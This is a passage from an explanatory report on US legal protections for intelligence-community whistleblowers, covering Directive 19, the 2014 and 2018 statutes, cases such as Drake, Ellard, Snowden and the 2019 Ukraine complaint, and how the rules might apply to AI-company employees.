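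In September 2018 the Special Counsel's office accepted the Justice Department's findings and closed Crane's complaint. Government Executive's *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018) describes this as clearing the staff of allegations that they had lied about and destroyed evidence. The official conclusion therefore goes against Crane's claim of deliberate destruction. His separate claim that officials gave the FBI the complainants' names remains an allegation.

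The FBI may not have needed those names. Hayden had already threatened members of the ThinThread team with discipline for lobbying Congress, according to Eddington, so the NSA knew who they were. An investigator looking for the source of articles about Trailblazer's failures would probably have started with its best-known critics, and the hotline's confidentiality could do little to protect people whose views the NSA already knew.

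The missing records hurt Drake's defence, whether or not anyone destroyed them deliberately, because his lawyers had sought them as evidence that he had cooperated with the auditors. A witness who is not allowed to keep classified papers at home depends on the inspector general's office to preserve such evidence.

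## The 2012 directive and 2014 statute: protection from reprisal and its results

When Thomas Drake helped the Pentagon's auditors, intelligence staff had no remedy of their own if an agency punished them for doing so. President Obama created one on 10 October 2012, about fifteen months after Drake's sentencing. His Presidential Policy Directive 19 forbids officials to retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing through approved channels. *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* (Aftergood, 2012) says Obama acted because Congress kept failing to extend the 1989 act to intelligence employees. In July 2014 Congress wrote similar protections into law as Title VI of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2014. Both the directive and the statute broadly prohibit reprisal, but they usually leave the final decision to the head of the accused agency.

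### Which reports qualify

The White House's directive, *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), protects an employee who reports to a supervisor in her direct chain of command, the head of her agency, its inspector general, the DNI, the ICIG, or anyone they have designated. It also protects her if she uses the 1998 procedure for urgent concerns or cooperates with an inspector general's audit, as Drake did, as long as she does not unlawfully disclose classified information in doing so.

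As under the 1989 act, a whistleblower must reasonably believe that her information shows lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This covers more than the definition of an urgent concern, because the problem need not involve an intelligence activity. Suppose an NSA analyst learns from a classified test that a commercial AI model could help criminals shut down hospitals. She could plausibly report a danger to public safety even if nobody had broken a law. Because the standard is reasonable belief, she would keep her protection even if the danger turned out to be smaller than she thought.

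The statute, codified in the U.S. Code as *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, adds the intelligence committees and their individual members as recipients. It also covers "mismanagement" even when it is not gross. But the disclosure must be "lawful", so an employee who took classified details to a committee member without following the security guidance would probably risk losing her protection.

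Unlike the directive, the 2014 law did not protect reports made to ordinary supervisors. Congress added them in 2022, along with supervisors elsewhere in the agency who are responsible for the subject of the report. The same amendments stopped agencies from denying protection because an employee had reported to the person she suspected, had not put her concern in writing, or had raised it as part of her normal duties. The last change matters to people who test systems for faults, because nearly everything they report is part of their normal duties.

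### What counts as reprisal

The directive bars reprisal in the form of dismissal, demotion, transfer, a poor performance evaluation, a decision about pay, the loss of training that would have led to promotion, or an order to undergo psychiatric testing. The statute's list omits psychiatric testing but ends with any other "significant change in duties, responsibilities, or working conditions", which may include it. Threatening any of these actions also counts as reprisal. In 2018 Congress extended the statute's protection to contractors' employees.

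Separate provisions in section B of the directive and section 3341(j) of Title 50 forbid officials from taking away a person's security clearance in reprisal. They cover the whole executive branch, including FBI staff, whom the other provisions exclude.

DeVine explains that the protections do not apply if the agency can show "by a preponderance of the evidence" (that is, more likely than not) that it would have taken the same action anyway. Without this defence, an employee who expected to lose her clearance for hiding a foreign bank account could keep it by filing a complaint the day before. But the defence is easier to prove for clearance decisions than for most staffing decisions. Officials who decide on clearances are supposed to resolve genuine doubts in favour of national security, so they can often point to an old debt or a careless answer on a form that would have justified the same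 result.

The protections also have a large exception for summary dismissal. The Director of the CIA can dismiss an employee by determining that this is in the interest of the United States, and the DNI has a similar power. Under a note to the 2014 law, the statutory protections do not apply when either official uses that power, so long as the agency tells the intelligence committees within 30 days. The directive is somewhat stricter because it requires the director to determine personally that the ordinary procedures are incompatible with national security, and to notify the agency's inspector general promptly.

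### How a claim proceeds

An employee who believes that her agency has retaliated against her follows these steps under the directive:

1. She takes her claim to the agency's inspector general, who reviews it and may recommend a remedy such as reinstatement, back pay, legal costs or compensatory damages.
2. The agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation but may decline it.
3. Once she has exhausted the agency's process, she may ask the ICIG for an External Review Panel of three inspectors general. The ICIG decides whether to convene one.
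4. The panel has 180 days to complete its review, which may consist only of reading the file. The inspector general who carried out the original review may not sit on it.
5. If the panel finds reprisal, it may recommend a remedy. The agency head has 90 days to tell the panel and the DNI what he or she has done.

Congress has since put the panel into the U.S. Code, where convening it remains at the ICIG's discretion.

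The panel, too, can only make recommendations. The DNI must alert the President if an agency head fails to reply within the 90 days, but an agency head can meet the requirement by replying on time that nothing will change. Intelligence employees have no counterpart to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order a remedy for civil servants.

The directive also sets no deadline for the agency's own review in step 1, even though the employee must complete that step before asking for a panel. The Daily Beast described in February 2018 how this affected a CIA officer known in court papers by the alias James Pars. Pars had been deputy chief of a CIA base, apparently at Bagram in Afghanistan. He reported that his chief was leading staff on unnecessary trips for food, shopping and exercise through areas that the Taliban hit with rockets. She gave him a critical performance review, the CIA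 ended his one-year posting after four months, and he was turned down for other jobs inside the agency.

Pars filed a reprisal claim in April 2015. Some 630 days later, when his lawsuit reached the court's docket in December 2016, the CIA's inspector general still had not ruled. The Daily Beast compares this with a 240-day limit. That limit does not appear in the directive and may come from the civil-service procedures that the directive tells agencies to imitate. Without an adverse ruling to appeal, Pars could not ask for a panel.

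He could not expect much from the court either. The directive ends with a statement that it creates no legally enforceable rights, and the Justice Department cited that language when it asked the judge to dismiss his case. According to DeVine, the statute's clearance provisions also permit neither judicial review nor a private lawsuit, and for other personnel actions the statute requires the President to provide for enforcement.

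### Why the clearance matters most

An intelligence officer can keep working after being denied a promotion, but not after losing her clearance, because she can no longer lawfully read the material her job requires. She usually cannot move to another agency or a defence contractor either, because they also need cleared staff. Drake resigned about five months after losing his clearance.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court made clearance decisions very hard to challenge. Thomas Egan had lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not examine whether the denial was justified. It reasoned that deciding whom to trust with secrets requires predicting a person's future conduct, and that the executive branch should make that prediction. Lower courts have since applied the same limit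 to themselves, although they have left open the possibility of intervening if an agency breaks its own procedures or violates the Constitution.

The board can still check that the agency followed a minimum procedure. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the employee should receive notice of the reasons, a chance to inspect the relevant evidence and reply to it, a written decision, and an appeal within the clearance system. The board's review can force an agency to repeat a badly run process, but the agency can then reach the same decision. In 1994, a House committee tried to add clearance decisions to the personnel actions covered by civil-service law. The Senate did not agree, and Congress has never expressly added them.

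The reasoning in *Egan* can also protect private employers. The law firm Jenner & Block describes a case in which a former employee named Johnson sued the defence company Raytheon for retaliation under the False Claims Act, which protects people who report fraud against the government. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it had no jurisdiction because judging Raytheon's conduct would mean judging the government's decision about Johnson's clearance. Johnson also argued that Raytheon should have transferred him instead of dismissing him, but the court found that he had offered no evidence that a transfer was feasible. Judge Higginson dissented, warning that the ruling would in effect immunise contractors whenever an employee had lost a clearance.

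The decision binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but a similar case could easily arise at an AI developer that does classified work. If the government withdrew an engineer's clearance after she reported a dangerous test result, the company could dismiss her, saying that she could no longer do her job. A court that followed the Fifth Circuit might refuse to consider whether her report was the real reason.

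Section B of the directive and section 3341(j) are meant to fill this gap by letting inspectors general review clearance decisions that courts will not. According to DeVine, an employee can also keep her employment status while she appeals, which preserves her income but does not restore her access to classified information. Such claims sometimes succeed. In the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024), investigators upheld a complaint that an official at a Navy cyberwarfare unit had recommended revoking someone's clearance in reprisal.

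### The George Ellard case

In May 2016, the first External Review Panel found that George Ellard, who had been the NSA's inspector general for about nine years, had retaliated against a whistleblower. In 2014, Ellard had publicly claimed that Edward Snowden "could have come to me" instead of leaking documents.

The complainant, an anonymous intelligence employee, had reported that nobody was properly investigating possible misconduct by senior NSA officials over the funding of a Nashville conference. He then did not get an assignment in the investigations office that Ellard ran. Just Security's *Whistleblower Reinstated in Job in Test Case for NSA and Intelligence Community* gives his account. The Defense Department's inspector general, who reviewed his reprisal claim first, did not substantiate it.

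He appealed to the ICIG, Charles McCullough, who would normally have chaired the panel. McCullough recused himself because Ellard had once been his boss, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *NSA Watchdog Removed for Whistleblower Retaliation*. The Justice Department's inspector general chaired the panel instead and chose colleagues from the CIA and the Treasury. The panel could have relied on the earlier file but interviewed witnesses itself, and it overturned the Defense Department's finding. The inquiry and deliberations took eight months, longer than the directive's 180 days if all of that time counts.

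Government Executive's *Why the NSA Inspector General Lost His Job (and Wants It Back)* (2016) reported that the NSA's director, Admiral Mike Rogers, had put Ellard on administrative leave and proposed to dismiss him. A government official told Just Security that the NSA had reinstated the complainant in the investigations office, as he had asked. The complainant called the new process "critical to my success personally and professionally".

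Ellard appealed to the Secretary of Defense, Ash Carter, who left office in January 2017 without deciding. The Trump administration's Pentagon then sided with Ellard. *Why is Mattis Declaring War on Whistleblowers?* (Eddington, 2017) reports that in July 2017 the Pentagon confirmed he still worked for the NSA. Ellard's lawyer explained the Pentagon's reasons in a statement reproduced in *The Curious Case Of Ex-NSA Inspector General George Ellard* (Libertarian Institute, 2017). The lawyer said the office of an Assistant Secretary of Defense had concluded that Ellard played no part in the decision about the assignment, and had called the panel's evidence of a retaliatory motive "so circumstantial and speculative that it lacks probity". By then, Ellard held the NSA's chair on the faculty of the National War College.

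It is hard to tell who was right. Two offices in the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, sided with Ellard, and three inspectors general from outside the department sided with the complainant. I give more weight to the outsiders because they had less reason to protect Ellard and questioned witnesses themselves. But the government has published neither the panel's report nor the memo that rejected it, and the public has only the quotations from the memo that a lawyer selected.

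The two outcomes are compatible in one respect, because Rogers could put the complainant in the investigations office without the Pentagon agreeing that Ellard had done anything wrong. The process worked for the complainant, but the official whom the panel held responsible avoided dismissal, and future complainants will have noticed both results.

The case also seems to have soured inspectors general on the directive. Irvin McCullough of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, told The Daily Beast that they had expected the first panel to judge a manager and were unhappy that it judged one of their own. McCullough is the former ICIG's son.

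### How often claimants win

By December 2016, about 18 people had appealed to the ICIG over a reprisal claim or asked for a panel, according to the Project On Government Oversight. The ICIG had convened a panel only in Ellard's case. Most claims therefore ended with the agencies' own inspectors general. The best account of what happened to those claims comes from a review that the ICIG's office never released.

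The review began in October 2016 with six inspectors, three of them on loan from other agencies. Unclassified memos from the review, obtained by The Daily Beast, record 190 allegations of reprisal between 2010 and 2016 at six organisations: the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Reconnaissance Office, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the DNI's office. The inspectors general investigated 61 of the allegations and ruled 57 unsubstantiated. They upheld one, at the DIA, after 742 days. The other three were presumably still open.

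| Organisation | Claims received | Claims investigated |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 62 | 13 |
| NSA | 56 | 12 |
| DIA | 50 | 19 |
| The other three together (by subtraction) | 22 | 17 |
| Total | 190 | 61 |

The three largest agencies investigated about a quarter of the claims they received, and the smaller organisations about three quarters. So a claimant's main difficulty at the largest agencies was getting an investigation. Some of those claims may have belonged with other offices. The CIA referred 21 of its 62 claims, mainly to the office that handles employment discrimination.

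The memos also described why claims fared badly. Investigators had no clear standard for reprisal cases and were unsure how much proof they needed. Some found the cases too difficult and slow compared with their other work, and even a dedicated investigator might struggle to connect a mediocre evaluation with a complaint made months earlier. Inspectors general also had little incentive to uphold claims, because they were judged largely by how much money they saved, and a successful claim could cost the agency back pay and legal fees.

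In April 2017 the ICIG's acting head, Wayne Stone, learned that one of the six inspectors was Pars, who was suing the CIA over his own claim. Stone removed him, and the next day stopped the whole review and locked away its files. Removing Pars was uncontroversial because he had an obvious conflict of interest that he had not disclosed, but stopping the review is harder to defend. Rob Johnson, a former deputy ICIG, told The Daily Beast that a single inspector could do little to distort a report built on verifiable numbers. He broadly confirmed the findings, though he attributed some of the problems to the difficulty of introducing a new policy.

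The office's general counsel was another possible source of bias. According to an official memo of a planning meeting, she had urged the inspectors to finish by Inauguration Day and conclude that the directive was working, which she thought would help it survive a change of president. The figures seem reliable enough to use, because they came from the agencies' records and because a senior official with no evident stake in Pars's lawsuit supported the general picture. But the ICIG's office declined to comment on them and has not published them.

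The Defense Department's inspector general, whose caseload includes military complaints, substantiated 3 per cent of the nearly 1,400 retaliation cases it closed in fiscal year 2016. At that rate, the agencies would have made about six findings of reprisal from the 190 claims, but they made one. Applied only to the 58 claims that reached a ruling, the same rate would give about two findings, which is barely different from one. Which comparison is fairer depends on how many of the Defense Department's cases closed without a full investigation.

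The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, later examined complaints of every kind. Its *Whistleblower Protection* (2020) found that six intelligence inspectors general received 5,794 complaints in the two years to September 2018 and opened 960 investigations, about one for every six complaints. By August 2019 they had closed 873 of these investigations, taking an average of 113 to 410 days depending on the office. Most of the complaints did not concern reprisal, so these figures don't measure how often reprisal claimants win. By these offices' standards, though, investigating only a third of reprisal claims does not seem unusually dismissive, while 742 days seems very slow.

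A low substantiation rate does not show that agencies are hiding reprisals. Some claimants lose because they made no protected disclosure or because their managers had good reasons for acting. The rate could also fall because a rule was working, since weak claims would make up a larger share of the remaining cases if managers stopped retaliating openly. The unreleased review concluded that the directive appeared to have had "no impact", but its data began in 2010, more than two years before Obama signed the directive, and the published figures do not separate claims from before and after the signing.

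The quality of the investigations is better evidence than the rate. Johnson said the inspectors had seen offices fail to interview witnesses they should have, let claims languish, or take no action. The Ellard panel did its own interviews and reached the opposite conclusion from the office that investigated first. One reversal cannot show how many other rulings were wrong, but panels could find out by reopening a random sample of rejected claims.

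A prospective complainant could, however, use the rate to judge roughly what to expect. An intelligence officer in 2016 who knew that one claimant in 190 had won at the agency level, after two years, would have had good reason to doubt the protection, even if most of the other 189 deserved to lose. If DeVine is right that trust in the official route determines whether people use it, that doubt is itself damaging.

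### The removal of Dan Meyer

Dan Meyer, Executive Director for Intelligence Community Whistleblower & Source Protection at the ICIG's office, was responsible for much of the work of persuading employees to trust the system. He told the Project On Government Oversight in 2016 that the directive was meant to let people report problems "without being forced to confront the fear of reprisal".

According to The Daily Beast, Meyer was dismissed from that post in December 2017. It called the dismissal unexpected and said the office was already facing criticism for cutting its whistleblower protection programme. It gave no reason, so it is unclear from its account whether his superiors objected to his work for whistleblowers or had some other complaint. Still, within a span of nine months, while it had no Senate-confirmed head, the office halted its review of reprisal claims and dismissed the official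 best known to potential complainants.

Michael Atkinson, President Trump's nominee to lead the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, promised at his confirmation hearing in January 2018 to put the office's "house in order". The next month, the inspectors general of the intelligence agencies met to discuss whistleblower training and agreed to set up a working group on whistleblowing, according to the office's *Oct 2017* (2018). The office's next report described exchanges with whistleblower advocacy groups and meetings with members of Congress, so some of the outreach had resumed without Meyer (Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2018).

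## Edward Snowden and the position of contractors

Obama's 2012 directive did not protect the jobs of contractors' employees. Eight months after he signed it, one of them, Edward Snowden, gave journalists a large collection of classified NSA documents. Officials said he should have complained through the proper channels, and he answered that those channels did not protect contractors. A complaint about the programme in his best-known disclosure would also have gone to people who had already approved that programme.

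Snowden was a CIA technician and then a contract systems administrator for the NSA in Hawaii. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he began mass downloads in the summer of 2012, two weeks after a reprimand for copying a senior NSA executive into an argument about computer updates. He approached the journalist Glenn Greenwald that December. In March 2013 he joined the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which gave him access to more documents, and in May he flew to Hong Kong. On 5 June *The Guardian* published the first story, about a secret court order requiring Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records. He later received asylum in Russia.

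### Whether he complained first

In March 2014 Snowden told the European Parliament that he had reported "clearly problematic programs" to more than ten NSA officials. He also said he had questioned the agency's interpretation of the law, and he invited members of Congress to ask the NSA about it.

The government released one email exchange that May. On 5 April 2013 Snowden had asked the NSA's lawyers about a training course that seemed to give statutes and executive orders equal rank. A lawyer replied three days later that an executive order has the force of law but cannot override a statute, and Snowden did not write back.

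In the email, Snowden named no programme and alleged no wrongdoing, so it was neither an urgent concern nor a protected disclosure, although someone worried about the President's surveillance powers might well ask the same question. He sent it about nine months after the mass downloads began and four months after he first approached Greenwald.

The House Intelligence Committee found no evidence that Snowden made any other attempt to question the legality or morality of surveillance. In June 2012 he visited an NSA compliance office after failing a course on Section 702, the law that lets the agency target foreigners abroad. The training officer remembered him complaining about the course, which he called rigged, but not about the surveillance itself. He also knew that inspectors general took complaints, because in 2006 he had contacted the CIA's inspector general about how his managers treated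 him, before dropping the matter.

The committee's evidence was mostly second-hand. Its staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid disturbing a possible prosecution. They spoke instead to officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The co-workers may have had reason to deny hearing any warnings, since one who had shared his login credentials with Snowden lost his clearance. But one co-worker recalled Snowden saying that the NSA was not violating Americans' privacy rights. Snowden may have made critical remarks that nobody reported, but a formal complaint would normally leave a record, and no such record has become public.

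Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received archives of documents from Snowden, called the committee's executive summary "aggressively dishonest" in a commentary for The Century Foundation. He disputed several claims that the summary used to portray Snowden as a habitual liar. For example, the summary said Snowden never obtained a high school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen official records showing that he passed the test in May 2004.

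The House Intelligence Committee published its full report, with redactions, in December 2016. In a footnote, the committee acknowledged that an associate of Snowden claimed to have seen such records, but replied that Snowden himself wrote in 2006 that he had no diploma. Gellman had an obvious interest in defending his source. His corrections still suggest that the committee was too ready to believe the worst of Snowden, though they do not supply the missing complaint.

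### A programme its overseers had approved

The committee says Snowden could have brought his concerns to it. The telephone-records programme is the best test of that claim, because courts later examined whether the programme was legal.

From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered telephone companies to give the NSA their customers' call records in bulk. The court meets in secret, and at that time it normally heard only the government's side. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain business records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The court renewed its approval roughly every 90 days. The House and Senate intelligence committees knew about the programme, and in 2011 Congress extended section 215 for another four years.

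If an analyst working for an NSA contractor had concluded in 2012 that section 215 did not permit the bulk collection of phone records, she could have complained to an inspector general, because a serious violation of law can be an urgent concern. The inspector general would then have had 14 days to decide whether her complaint appeared credible, when courts had been approving the collection for years. The complaint might also have looked like a policy dispute, which does not qualify as an urgent concern. The House Intelligence Committee writes that Snowden "generally disagreed with NSA surveillance programs on policy and constitutional grounds".

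If the analyst's complaint had reached the intelligence committees, they would have learned little from it. Two members of the Senate committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, already thought the government was stretching the statute. They had been warning since 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how officials interpreted it, but secrecy rules prevented them from describing the interpretation. Both would have been allies to the analyst, but they were already doing most of what they could.

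She might have had a stronger complaint in March 2013, when the DNI, James Clapper, told Wyden at a public hearing that the NSA did not collect any type of data on millions of Americans, at least "not wittingly". Snowden later called this testimony his breaking point, although the committee points out that his mass downloads had started eight months earlier. A false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity is itself an urgent concern. But members who knew about the programme could already tell the answer was wrong, and the 1998 procedure gave an employee no way to correct it for the rest of Congress or the public.

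In May 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that section 215 did not authorise the programme. It rejected the argument that everyone's call records were "relevant" to an investigation because some might prove useful later. The government argued that Congress had endorsed its interpretation by renewing the law, but the court would not infer approval of an interpretation that the public and many members of Congress did not know about. The next month Congress passed a law ending the NSA's bulk collection. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit also held, in *United States v. Moalin*, that the programme had exceeded the statute, but it upheld the four defendants' convictions.

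These rulings don't show that the overseers acted in bad faith. A federal trial judge had upheld the programme in 2013, so a reasonable lawyer could defend it. But the overseers had approved the programme for seven years, and two appeals courts later found that Congress had never authorised it. A complaint to those same overseers would probably not have changed their position.

The appeals courts heard from an opponent of the programme, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which could sue because it was a Verizon customer and the leaked order covered its records. Before the leak, an outsider would have struggled to prove that the programme affected them. Congress addressed part of this problem in the 2015 law, which provides for outside lawyers to argue before the secret court when a case raises a new or significant legal question. These lawyers can challenge the government's position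 without making it public.

The same difficulty could arise with AI. Suppose officials approve a model's release after reading classified test results, and an engineer thinks they misread them. A channel that sends her concern back to those officials would do little to help. She needs to report to someone who had no part in the decision and can get independent technical advice. Adding recipients would not help much if they had all approved the release.

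But this does not mean an employee may publish whenever the overseers disagree with her. Elected members of Congress and federal judges had accepted the telephone programme. Millions of people hold clearances, and if each could overrule the overseers whenever she felt sure of her legal argument, the government could keep very few secrets, even ones that protect people.

### The documents about other things

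Snowden also took many documents unrelated to telephone records. The House Intelligence Committee says he removed about 1.5 million documents, and that the vast majority had no connection with programmes affecting personal privacy. His download tools copied whatever they could reach on the networks rather than searching for evidence of abuse. He went through colleagues' network drives and took personal information about thousands of government employees and contractors.

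The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents. By June 2016 it had identified 13 high-risk issues, according to highlights published by the House Intelligence Committee. Eight related to military capabilities that the public version does not name. The committee warned that American troops would be in greater danger in a future conflict if Russia or China had the information, and it expected the government to eventually spend billions of dollars limiting the damage.

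Gellman disputes the number of documents. He quotes Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, as saying that the agency could only count what Snowden "touched, what he may have downloaded". Gellman accepts that the disclosures did some damage but thinks they did more good than harm. He also questions what should count as damage. After he reported that the NSA was breaking into the links between technology companies' data centres, the companies encrypted those links. The agency probably lost some intelligence as a result, but it could still ask the companies for data through legal process.

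Outsiders cannot easily judge how much harm Snowden did. The Defense Department estimated the greatest possible damage by assuming that an adversary has every file. Snowden denies sharing the full collection with anyone, and by August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of it. The committee says even the published documents caused massive damage, but its examples are blacked out.

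The main argument against Snowden's copying does not depend on exactly how many files he took. The rulings of 2015 and 2020 concerned one programme, which a single court order was enough to reveal, so they cannot justify taking files about military capabilities. A cleared channel has an advantage here, because an inspector general can examine the order that worries a complainant without anyone copying other files from the network.

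### What the law offered a contractor in 2013

The law on contractors has changed several times. The table combines DeVine's history with the amendment notes in the U.S. Code and the committee's account of the July 2013 change.

| Date | Change | Effect on an intelligence contractor's employee |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act | She can send an urgent concern to Congress, but has no remedy for reprisal. |
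| October 2012 | Directive 19 | Its protection of jobs does not extend to her. |
| July 2013 | Amendments to the Defense Department's contractor statute take effect | They exclude contractors of intelligence agencies. |
| 2014 | Title VI and Intelligence Community Directive 120 | Title VI makes no mention of her. Directive 120, which sets out how agencies apply Directive 19, protects her clearance but not her job. |
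| January 2018 | Section 110 of Public Law 115-118 | It protects both her job and her clearance. |
| 2022 | Two sets of amendments | She can make a protected report to her own company's managers. |

The 2010 law that created the ICIG had also forbidden reprisals for complaints to that office. But it covered complaints from "an employee of the intelligence community" and prohibited reprisal by "any employee" in a position to carry it out. It is unclear whether the ban applied to a private company's managers, and the law set up no procedure for enforcing it.

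The House Intelligence Committee nevertheless argues that the law protected Snowden. It relies first on a 1982 Defense Department regulation that required employees and contractors to report questionable intelligence activities. Senior officials had to ensure that "no adverse action" followed against an employee who did so, and the committee adds "or contractor" in brackets when it quotes this provision. The official in charge of whistleblowing at the ICIG's office, a post Dan Meyer held until 2017, told the committee's staff that these procedures would have helped protect Snowden.

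That may be right about the Pentagon's own conduct. But the regulation instructed Pentagon officials, and the committee does not identify anyone who could have ordered Booz Allen to rehire Snowden.

The committee also says that the Defense Department's contractor statute, then section 2409 of Title 10, "likely" covered Snowden. But it says the statute mainly concerned violations of law related to a Defense Department contract, and that he had made no claim of that kind. If that description is right, the statute would probably not have protected a complaint about the telephone programme.

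Snowden was wrong if he meant that a contractor could not lawfully complain. The committee says it routinely receives disclosures from contractors, and it offers them "a measure of informal source protection". But he had good reason to think that he could lose his job and have no reliable way to get it back. The prosecution of Thomas Drake, which he later cited, would not have reassured him.

### The 2018 amendment

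Congress closed most of this gap on 19 January 2018, when it extended Title VI's protections to contractors' employees in section 110 of a law that also renewed Section 702. The U.S. Code defines these employees as people who work for a contractor, subcontractor, grantee, subgrantee or personal services contractor of a covered intelligence agency. The covered agencies are the CIA, the NSA, the DIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, the DNI's office, and any other unit the President designates because it mainly does intelligence work. Section 110 gave FBI contractors separate but similar protection.

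The ban on reprisal applies to the company's managers as well as to government officials. A company cannot excuse a dismissal by saying an agency official asked for it, unless the official had the authority to give the instruction and left the company no choice. If the NSA properly ordered an AI developer to take an engineer off a classified project, the developer could probably rely on that exception, even if the agency was reacting to her report.

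Title VI requires only a reasonable belief. If the 2018 amendment had existed in 2012, the analyst who doubted the telephone programme could therefore have complained to the ICIG and still had a claim against reprisal, even if the ICIG disagreed with her. The amendment would have protected her job, but it would not have made anyone more likely to stop the programme.

Her claim would still depend on the executive branch, because the statute gives her no express right to sue her employer.

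### The general contractor statutes

Employees of most other government contractors have a stronger remedy. Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code protects them when they report gross mismanagement of a federal contract, a related violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, a law enforcement agency, or a manager at their company responsible for dealing with misconduct.

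An employee who suffers reprisal can follow these steps:

1. She complains to the inspector general of the agency concerned within three years.
2. Unless the complaint is frivolous or falls outside the statute, the inspector general investigates and reports within 180 days. With her consent, this period can grow by up to another 180 days.
3. The agency head has 30 days to decide. He or she can order the company to reinstate her and to pay compensation and legal costs.
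4. If the agency head refuses, or has not acted within 210 days of her complaint, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury.

Her employment contract cannot waive these rights. According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Scope of subpart*, contractors of the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard come under a separate statute, section 4701 of Title 10 (formerly section 2409).

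Intelligence work falls outside both statutes. Section 4712 does not apply to intelligence agencies. It also does not cover a report by an intelligence contractor's employee if the report relates to an intelligence agency's activity or contains something she discovered while the company was working for such an agency. Section 4712 does not create any right to disclose classified information either.

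The exclusion depends on the report as well as on the employer. Suppose an AI developer supplies the same model to the NSA and to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses it in hospitals. An engineer on the hospital project discovers that the model gives dangerous advice about drug doses. Section 4712 should protect her if she reports this to the department's inspector general. If she had found the same fault while working on the NSA contract, it would not protect her, and she would have to rely on the 2018 protections and hope that the executive branch enforced them.

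### Which AI company staff would qualify

An AI employee's position now depends heavily on her company's customers.

| Her employer's government work | Can she send an urgent concern to Congress? | What protects her job? |
|---|---|---|
| A contract with the NSA or another covered intelligence agency | Yes, if it concerns an intelligence activity | The 2018 amendment, which the executive branch enforces |
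| Only a civilian contract, such as one with Veterans Affairs | No | Section 4712, with a possible jury trial |
| Only a Defense Department contract outside intelligence | No | Section 4701 |
| None | No | None of these laws |

The first row may include more people than it seems to. The 2018 definition covers "an employee of a contractor" and does not say that the employee must work on the government contract. If one part of an AI developer works for the NSA, the definition, read literally, could protect an engineer on the company's consumer products who warns her manager that a model poses a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Section 4712 is similarly broad and does not expressly require a public danger to arise from the contract. But Congress wrote both laws with government work in mind, and a court or an agency might read them more narrowly.

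People in the last row have the weakest position, even if they know about the same danger. The 2024 provision on classified disclosures would protect an engineer from prosecution for taking a classified test result to an intelligence inspector general, but the 2018 amendment would not protect her from dismissal. An engineer at a company that lends its models to the government for testing without a contract or grant could be in the same position. A freelance tester may also not be an "employee" of the developer.

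Some employees may not know which row of the table applies to them. Section 4712 requires agencies to make sure that contractors give their staff written notice of their rights. The 2018 amendment does not require this, and according to DeVine, the whistleblower training that Directive 19 requires does not cover contractors. An agency may also classify the existence of an intelligence contract, so an engineer without a clearance could be protected because of a contract she is not allowed to know about.

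## The 2019 Ukraine complaint

Edward Snowden bypassed the cleared channels, but in August 2019 another intelligence employee used them much as Congress had intended, to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president for help with his re-election. Michael Atkinson, by then the ICIG, found the complaint urgent and credible. Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI, did not forward it to Congress because government lawyers advised him that it was not an "urgent concern" and that he had no duty to forward it. The law at the time did not specify whose opinion should prevail on whether a complaint was an urgent concern.

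### Atkinson's finding

Atkinson's office received the complaint on 12 August. It consisted of a letter to the chairmen of the two intelligence committees and a classified appendix. The complainant had not heard the 25 July telephone call between Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, and relied on White House officials' accounts of it. The officials said Trump had asked Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the 2020 election, and his son Hunter.

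Atkinson took the full 14 days the law allowed. In his letter to Maguire of 26 August, he acknowledged signs of the complainant's "arguable political bias" in favour of a rival candidate (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). But the complainant had authorised access to the information and knew the subject well, and Atkinson's staff had found other evidence that supported the allegation. They did not ask the White House for its record of the call, because Atkinson expected long negotiations over access and thought he could decide without it whether the complaint appeared credible. He did ask the White House to preserve the record for any later investigation.

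Atkinson had more difficulty showing that the complaint met the definition of an urgent concern. In 2019 the problem had to relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" within the DNI's responsibility and authority. Atkinson reasoned that an official who sought foreign help in an election might be breaking campaign finance law, and would in any case be committing a serious abuse. Foreign intelligence services that knew about it might also exploit it. To connect the complaint to an intelligence activity, he pointed out that the DNI led the government's intelligence work against foreign election interference. Six days before the call, the DNI's office had created a senior post for election threats.

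### The Office of Legal Counsel opinion

Maguire had until 2 September to forward the complaint. He first asked the White House Counsel's Office whether executive privilege covered the call, and it replied that much of the complaint was privileged, according to DeVine's summary of his testimony. His general counsel also consulted the Office of Legal Counsel, which said on 3 September that he did not have to forward it.

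The Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) rests on the definition of "intelligence activity," which Atkinson had struggled with. The office interpreted the term as work the intelligence community does under the DNI's supervision, such as collecting intelligence or catching spies. The President does not belong to the intelligence community, because the statutory list of its members omits the Executive Office of the President. His call was diplomatic and did not involve gathering intelligence.

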